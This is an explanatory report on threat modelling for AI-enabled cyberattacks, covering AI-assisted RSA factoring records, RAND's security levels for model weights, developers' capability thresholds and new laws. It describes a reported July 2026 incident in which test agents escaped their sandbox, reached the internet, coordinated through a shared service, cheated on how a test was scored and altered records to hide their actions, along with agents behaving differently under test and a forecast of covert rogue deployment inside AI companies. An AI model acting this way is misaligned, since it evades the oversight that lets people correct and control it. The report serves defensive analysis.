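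Anthropic's paper, published on 30 November, described an attack on some of the newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers, not on RSA. The same day, a group of cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They calculated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer. They expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and said the key question was whether improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the systems people use.

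The cryptographers also advised organisations to continue switching to the newer methods. Anyone who concluded from the news that no encryption was safe and therefore stopped switching would have kept older systems that a quantum computer could break with far less work.

### What experts expected in 2018

Past predictions can show how well people anticipate harmful uses of AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered only AI that already existed, at least in early research, or was plausible within five years.

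The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper by replacing skilled labour, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. It also predicted new attacks, including automated hacking, voice impersonation and corrupting AI systems with false data. It said attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

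Much of this has happened. The FBI's warning about ARTEX describes unskilled people running complex operations, and Pliny the Liberator's hidden text corrupted a DeepSeek model. The prediction about tracing attackers is harder to judge. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within two days. But Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, told Defense One that investigators often recognise a country's hackers by their habits, and that these habits may disappear if everyone uses similar agents.

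The predictions were less accurate about timing. The five years after publication ended in February 2023, but the clearest cases of AI carrying out most of a break-in date from 2025 and 2026. Some of the predictions were also so broad that they were almost certain to come true.

The largest gap in Brundage and colleagues' threat model came from a deliberate choice of scope. They considered only cases in which a person or organisation used AI to harm someone's security, or compromised an AI system to do so. They excluded unintended harm, leaving that subject to AI safety researchers. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have fallen outside their threat model even if they had foreseen it in detail, because nobody ordered it.

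A past forecast of AI misuse listed possible attacks, but one of its less prominent predictions has held up better than that list. The prediction was that AI would progress fastest on tasks that can be simulated accurately, give quick signals of success, and have plenty of data on human performance. Hacking exercises largely fit that description, since a computer can simulate the target and score the result. Although the prediction didn't include a specific attack, defenders could have used it to decide where to look for new abilities.

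### A sandbox escape set in 2029

The March 2026 work that defined HACCAs includes a short fictional scenario set in 2029, in which American intelligence agencies test a prototype that can hide in enemy networks for months. The prototype passes the test, then escapes. Four months after the scenario came out, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox.

| | The 2029 scenario | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Government intelligence agencies | A company |
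| What was tested | A system built for secret operations | An unreleased general research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many escaped | One system, which could make backup copies | Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other |
| The way out | An unexpected flaw in the software that isolated the sandbox | Weaknesses in the sandbox and unknown flaws in a shared software service |
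| Discovery | An engineer noticed strange logs many hours later | A monitoring tool raised the decisive alert 11 days after agents reached the internet |
| Motive | Unknown | To learn how a test was scored and cheat on it |
| Public knowledge | The agencies could not tell anyone | The victim announced the attack within three days of stopping it, and OpenAI followed five days later |
| Aftermath | The system survived and attacked cloud companies months later | OpenAI shut down the model and removed what its agents had left behind |

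The scenario matches the events best on points familiar in computer security for decades, such as a flaw in the isolating software and slow detection. It differs most on two points specific to AI, the number of agents and what they were trying to do.

Some of the differences favour defenders. OpenAI ran its agents on its own computers, so it could stop them, and it had records of their reasoning. The fictional agencies, by contrast, had given their prototype a copy of its own weights.

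The scenario was an illustration, not a forecast, so its date is not strong evidence that the researchers misjudged the timing. The agents of July 2026 were not HACCAs, because OpenAI supplied and paid for their computers. The estimate that HACCAs will become feasible between 2028 and 2030 could still be right. But anyone who postponed planning for a sandbox escape until then would have been about two years late.

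### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of the three people who investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. Afterwards she listed five things she had been very wrong about beforehand. She had assumed that:

- a few agents had escaped separately, or one agent had started several helpers
- reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other might be a misunderstanding
- the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks
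- agents would not give up their own chance of success to help others
- agents would not make sophisticated attempts to hide what they had done

The investigators found out how far the agents had gone in altering their records only on the second-to-last day of their work.

Cotra's surprise is good evidence that these systems are hard to anticipate, because she studies AI misbehaviour for a living, had read OpenAI's first public account, and was trying to describe an event that had already happened. However, her list of surprises leaves out whatever she had guessed correctly, and it comes from a single unusual case.

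At the end of August 2026, Cotra also predicted that within six months leading agents would be capable of a rogue deployment, meaning that they could keep running secretly inside an AI company against its wishes. She thought such a deployment might eventually grow into a takeover of the company, and called this her personal view.

The six months run until about the end of February 2027, but the prediction may be hard to check. If nobody has found a rogue deployment by then, agents may have been unable to start one, able but not inclined to try, or successful at hiding it.

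### The record for breaking RSA keys

Encryption offers a cleaner test because researchers can measure how hard it is to attack. An RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can read the messages and forge signatures. Nadia Heninger, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, explained in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that researchers regularly try to set factoring records so that they know how long keys need to be.

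| Date | Length of the number | How |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 795 bits | Heninger's team |
| Early 2020 | 829 bits | The same team, with about 2,700 years of work by one processor core |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition, with its Devin agents |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | Stephen Weis of Anthropic, with Claude |

The record rose by 33 bits in about six and a half years and then by 34 bits in 16 days. Anyone planning around the pace of the early 2020s would have been badly surprised. But Heninger's team had also added 34 bits within about three months, without AI agents, so the long pause may have been partly because so few people were trying.

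Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu's factorization of RSA-260 in September used existing free software and a known method, not one discovered by AI. The agents helped him adapt the software to graphics processors and tune it, which made the longest stage about ten times cheaper. The main computation still took about 4,900 processor-days, worth around $414,000, over two weeks. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two primes, so anyone can multiply them to check his result. He used otherwise idle processors, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

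Current guidance calls for keys of at least 2,048 bits. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key gives about 74 bits of security, which means that breaking it takes roughly 2⁷⁴ steps. The usual estimates are 2⁸⁰ for a 1,024-bit key and 2¹¹² for a 2,048-bit key. At Lu's cost per step,

cost for 1,024 bits = $414,000 × 2⁶ ≈ $26 million

cost for 2,048 bits = $414,000 × 2³⁸ ≈ $114 quadrillion

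This rough estimate ignores the extra memory that longer keys require. It would put an old 1,024-bit key within the budget of an OC5 operation and a 2,048-bit key beyond anyone's. The guidance remained sound despite the surprise because it had a wide safety margin. A company that had chosen a key only a little longer than the longest one publicly broken would have been vulnerable.

Researchers working without AI produced a greater surprise that autumn. A team from San Diego and Inria, a French research institute, wrote all its code by hand and showed that forging an RSA signature can be easier than factoring the key if the attacker first gets temporary access to a service that uses the private key. Cryptographers had believed the two were equally hard. Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack on a 1,024-bit key took the equivalent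 of 1,380 years on one core, compared with at least 500,000 years for factoring it. Heninger, who took part, said that AI and graphics processors would "almost certainly" reduce the cost further.

The attack works only if the service signs messages without padding, which is fixed data added before signing to protect against forgery. The attacker must also make an enormous number of requests, which a well-run service would probably block, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*.

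About five weeks later, Google DeepMind's agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, weakened one of those conditions by proving that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls roughly half or more of the signed data. Their version also needed 3.5 times less processor time, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained safe from it.

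A list of known attacks would have needed at least two important corrections in a few months, one from people and one from AI agents guided by people. The limit based on the resources an attack requires, with a wide margin added, needed none for keys of the recommended length. This covers only public research, though, and an intelligence service that found a method requiring fewer resources would have good reason to keep it secret.

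### Ways to keep a threat model up to date

Goldstein and Sastry propose assessing a possible misuse in three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, performance is how well and how cheaply it does so compared with other methods, and observed use is whether people do it in practice. Each stage needs different evidence. For an attack on a company network, AISI's first complete run through The Last Ones established plausibility, and the success rate and cost over many runs measured performance. The FBI's reports of real break-ins are evidence of observed use, but they are an incomplete sample because successful attackers hide.

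Goldstein and Sastry recommend a safety margin at the first stage. Testers should treat a misuse as plausible if the system almost succeeds at it and retraining could plausibly close the gap. For a self-improving system, assessors also have to repeat the first stage whenever the model or its scaffolding changes substantially.

The method can assess a misuse only after somebody has thought of it. It also treats early testing as a chance to find dangers before they reach the public, but the attack on Hugging Face took place during such a test.

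Experts can identify more possible misuses. A company's staff know its systems best, but they may think alike or have an interest in playing down the risks. Outside testers bring other expertise, although confidentiality agreements can stop them from speaking publicly. A third party, such as a government institute, could organise the testing for several companies. Bollinger and colleagues want each team to include people who know the setting where the system will operate, as well as AI specialists.

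Scenarios are useful even when their details turn out wrong. A team that had worked through the 2029 story could have asked who would notice if an agent found a flaw in its sandbox, and what the team would do about it. The team would have learned more by changing the story, for instance by replacing the single system with a thousand agents.

Bollinger and colleagues borrow two exercises from intelligence analysis. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they take for granted and ask what would make it false. In an analysis of competing hypotheses, they list several explanations for an event and look for evidence against each, since most evidence fits more than one. For example, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network on 27 June. The scanning fitted both an ordinary cyber test and agents that had left their assigned work, but a shared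 message board fitted the second explanation much better.

Repeated measurement also helps. In *Evasive Intelligence* (2026), Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin recommend unpredictable new tests after a system is in use, because an agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and let outsiders lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. Well-funded attacks that failed are also some of the best evidence a defender can have, and the cryptographers in CIRG ask AI companies to publish their failures, including which encryption systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies spent on each.

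They also recommend building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one encryption method with another, which reduces the harm from a wrong prediction. The same principle applies to passwords, software suppliers and AI models.

A defender can turn the key assumptions check into a routine by writing next to each assumption the observation that would overturn it.

| Assumption | Observation that would overturn it | Position in early December 2026 |
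|---|---|---|
| Agents in a sandbox cannot reach the internet. | A test agent connects to any outside address without permission. | Overturned at OpenAI by 26 May |
| Nobody can afford to factor a 2,048-bit RSA key. | A published method cuts the estimate from 2¹¹² steps to near 2⁸⁰. | Stands, as far as the public knows |
| A person must approve each break-in. | Investigators find a working attack system with no approval step. | Overturned by exploit_agent |
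| Open-weight models stay at least four months behind closed ones at hacking. | An open-weight model takes over AISI's hardened network within four months of the first closed model. | Not yet observed |

An observation is useful if defenders are likely to see it in time. The theft of secrets protected by a 2,048-bit key would also overturn the second assumption, but the thief would not announce it. A fall in published estimates of the resources needed to break such a key is therefore a better warning. Even that warning may come too late for data that must stay secret for decades, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once a method of decrypting them exists.

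Someone must also be assigned to watch for the observation and have the authority to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let the test continue even though they had worked out that its agents were using the software service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network.

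## How threat models become capability thresholds and security requirements

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had to decide on the spot whether a warning was serious enough to stop a test. AI developers try to settle some such questions in advance by naming an ability that would make a model dangerous and the protection that a model with that ability will need. How strong that protection must be depends on the attackers it has to stop.

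### RAND's five security levels

RAND pairs each of its five levels of attacker with a security level, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login, basic staff training | – |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy openings (OC2) | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews | – |
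| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few people can reach the weights, and only through software that resists copying | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by capable states (OC4) | Isolated storage, with the most important protections built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the leading states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for all weights not in use by customers | 8 |

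To choose the measures, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each level of attacker. If a method scored above 1 for an attacker level, the matching security level had to include a defence against it. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

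RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 would "likely" stop their attackers, but describes SL5 only as a level at which a company could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

### An OC4 attacker who wants the weights

Suppose a company expects a standard operation by a capable state, with up to 100 staff and $10 million, and wants to stop it from copying the weights of its best model. The table shows the main requirements SL4 adds to SL3.

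| What the attacker may do | What SL4 must provide |
|---|---|
| Use many software flaws that nobody else knows about | Four independent layers of defence, with critical protections in hardware |
| Copy the weights out over the network | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| Read the weights while the model is running | Confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor during use |
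| Recruit an employee or gain influence over the company | An advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests for staff, and vetting of investors |
| Tamper with equipment or software before delivery | Code audits of the hardware, and a strict list of programs allowed to run |
| Enter the building or plant a device | More guards, a log of everyone who enters, and no personal devices near the machines |
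| Hide its traces | Logs that hardware protects from alteration, with automatic alerts |

The company must also keep testing these defences. RAND recommends manual and automated attempts to steal the weights, and a security team with experience of intelligence agencies.

The limit on outgoing data slows the theft of model weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and the hardware allows only 100 kilobytes a second out, copying them takes about 116 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and very harmful to it.

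Automated research makes it harder to keep the limit on outbound data low. Lermen expects 10,000 automated researchers to produce a trillion tokens a day, which is four terabytes at four bytes per token. A connection fast enough to carry all of that could also carry the weights out in six hours, or in 25 days if the thief hid them in 1% of the traffic. The company can avoid this by keeping the researchers' output on the isolated network too and letting only finished results out.

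Experts disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels cover only theft of weights, not tampering or theft of research ideas. RAND later proposed five parallel levels for research ideas, based on 44 methods of attack.

An AI agent that does research inside the company is a harder case for SL4 because the company has already let it past several barriers. Background checks and the threat of dismissal don't apply to it. The company can cheaply run thousands of integrity tests on it, but an agent that can recognise tests may behave well only during them.

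### Layers that fail together

SL4 requires four layers because RAND assumes that a state will defeat some of them. OpenAI has also called for independent layers of defence against autonomous attackers. How much the layers help depends on whether they really are independent. If a shared flaw defeats all three of a company's controls with probability s, and otherwise each control fails independently with probability f, then

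chance that all three fail = s + (1 − s) × f³

If three controls each fail 10% of the time and have no shared flaw, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. A shared flaw that defeats them all 5% of the time raises this to about 5%. Adding five more controls with the same flaw would leave it at about 5%, but it would fall to about 1.1% if the shared flaw defeated them only 1% of the time.

In July, for example, OpenAI relied partly on one software service to separate its test agents from each other and from the internet, so agents that took over the service got past both barriers.

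A more capable attacker can also weaken every control at once. If an improved model raises the failure rate of each of three controls from 10% to 30%, the chance that all three fail rises 27-fold, from 0.1% to 2.7%, even if the controls share no flaw. A company that relies on layered controls therefore has to retest them after each large improvement in attackers' models.

### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

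Protecting weights mainly delays an attacker from obtaining a dangerous system. The paper that defined HACCAs lists this as one of four groups of defences.

| Group | Aim | Examples | Who does most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous systems | Secure weights, earlier access for trusted defenders | AI developers |
| Defend | Leave attackers fewer ways in | Safer AI-written code, automatic discovery and repair of flaws | Software makers and possible targets |
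| Detect | Notice an attack | Known signs of AI agents, shared reports, decoys designed to attract agents | Targets and security firms |
| Disrupt | Stop an attack already under way | Cutting off computing power, money or network access | Cloud providers, banks and governments |

The groups can make up for each other's failures. The operator of exploit_agent ran some models on their own machines, so it was too late to delay access to those models. But the system attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed, so its targets could have defended themselves by updating promptly. In the Binance theft, the first three groups failed to stop the thieves, but disruption later froze or intercepted much of the money.

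Different organisations run the four groups, so one mistake is less likely to defeat them all than to defeat several controls inside one company. The last two groups need time to work, so fast attacks are a problem for them. The proposal presents its measures as starting points because few people have tested defences designed specifically for autonomous attackers.

### Which security work to do first

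Gekker and colleagues ranked the work that might improve AI security. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the computers they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance.

The paper drew its ideas from interviews with specialists, and 14 workshop participants then refined and scored them. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance with the effort required and the amount of work already under way. A neglected task that took little effort could therefore rank above a more important one that took a lot of effort or was already well covered. Because so few people did the scoring, a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little. The paper describes the situation in early 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face that July might have raised the score for importance.

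Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, and two of them founded the company and own shares in it. The paper's second most cost-effective priority is a specification for top-tier security tests. Irregular sells such tests and could profit from this priority, according to the disclosure statement. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to its independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the method and recommendations. The statement doesn't list threat modelling of AI self-attacks as a conflict of interest, although that priority also calls for new evaluation tools, and Irregular works in that field.

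### The thresholds developers have set

A developer's framework starts with what a model can do, then considers which attackers it might help or what kind of attacker it might become. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the wording of the two 2025 documents may have changed.

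| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from faster AI research | Other threats develop very quickly, and the global balance of power shifts | AI outpaces safeguards and human oversight | Dangerous abilities arrive faster than people can manage them |
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, probably because of AI | High: every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |
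| What follows | More monitoring, security research and outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: stop development until suitable safeguards exist | A safety review, with security around SL3 for acceleration and SL4 for full automation |
| Threshold for cyberattack | None of its own | High: automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws. Critical: new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm |
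| What follows | – | High: safeguards against misuse and stronger security. Critical: stop development, as above | A safety review and security around SL2 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for faster research in most detail. Under this definition, progress doubles if the company achieves in one year what would normally take two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily double progress.

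The pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without major help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

For a model past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that nobody, including teams backed by top-tier states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security around SL4. But RAND defines SL4 as security meant to stop most *standard* operations by capable states. A leading state might well give top priority to stealing a system that automates AI research, and the SL5 Task Force assumes that it would. If it did, SL4 would be one level too low for Anthropic's aim. Anthropic plans ambitious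 security research aimed at the best-resourced attackers, but it may not succeed in time.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing in which Anthropic described its position on the threshold as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

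A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it tentatively judged that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A good reason to let expectations count is that a company that waits for benchmark results to show faster progress will act late, after the research behind those results is over. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models.

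METR also criticised the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That version said the speed-up was less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

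METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the later evidence showed that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold.

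The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, so even careful measurement could not have established in August whether the true value was below 2. An investor or regulator who read only "less than two" could not have known how close the result was to 2.

The announcement has few automatic consequences. Anthropic requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but it has not said that any current model has done so. It also promises to delay development if it is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, unless it can show that the catastrophic risk is contained. Clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models would be hard to get. A similar promise applies if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures. In its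 filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

### What the thresholds would miss

The companies' numbers differ a lot. If AI tripled a developer's rate of progress, the developer would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. If that fivefold pace had to last three months to count, the developer would by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's alternative test, whether an agent can do research better than people, could give an earlier warning. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" and gives no number.

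Anthropic's threshold can also miss a large contribution from AI. If a shortage of good ideas halved the pace of progress and AI then doubled it back to normal, AI would account for half of the progress, but the overall pace would be unchanged. In July 2026, Anthropic changed the policy to make clear that a constant or slowing pace would not count, because it wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a reasonable aim, but a company in this position would depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering any of the extra monitoring.

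The thresholds for cyberattack depend on terms that are hard to define. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in AISI's test network seems close to OpenAI's Critical level, but whether it qualifies depends on whether that unguarded network counts as "hardened" and whether the model's strategy was new. Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold, so a model that became much better at breaking into networks without speeding up AI research could cross none of its four thresholds. Anthropic could still restrict such a model under its other rules.

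All three companies also mostly assess what a model can do at the time of testing, so a model that scores below a threshold might cross it later with better scaffolding or as part of a large group of agents.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

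The argument for this change is that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company stops developing models while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to study the newest models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

But every developer can make the same argument, and then none will stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust it. He also notes that the industry-wide recommendations are Anthropic's own account of what safety requires, which implies that anything less is not enough.

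Anthropic has given other people some power to check on it. It must show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and it pays for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures. It also had the right to veto a review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says Anthropic made no redactions and did not cause the reviewers to change any conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence for the assessment of acceleration, and outsiders can't judge whether its reasons were sound.

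In a separate study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND identified four elements of successful security rules: capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Developers' own frameworks contain requirements and some checks, but enforcement has to come from outside them.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules now cover some of the same ground.

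| Rules | What developers must analyse | What they must publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Risks including cyberattack and loss of control, and which attackers their security should withstand | A safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company | A safety framework with the developer's thresholds; serious incidents to the state within 15 days |
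| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Severe risks from their most advanced models | A safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar risks to the California law | A safety framework, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to requiring a threat model, since signatories must name the attackers they plan for, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The American laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

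None of these rules sets a figure for how much faster AI research may become. Under the California law, a developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds, and can be fined up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework. The fine makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to less.

Anthropic has a legal compliance document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticisms by listing precautions that Anthropic had taken to its own considerable disadvantage, including supporting SB 53. If Calvin is right about the document, the legally enforceable promises are weakest for internal models, which do the automated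 research and can't be tested by outsiders.
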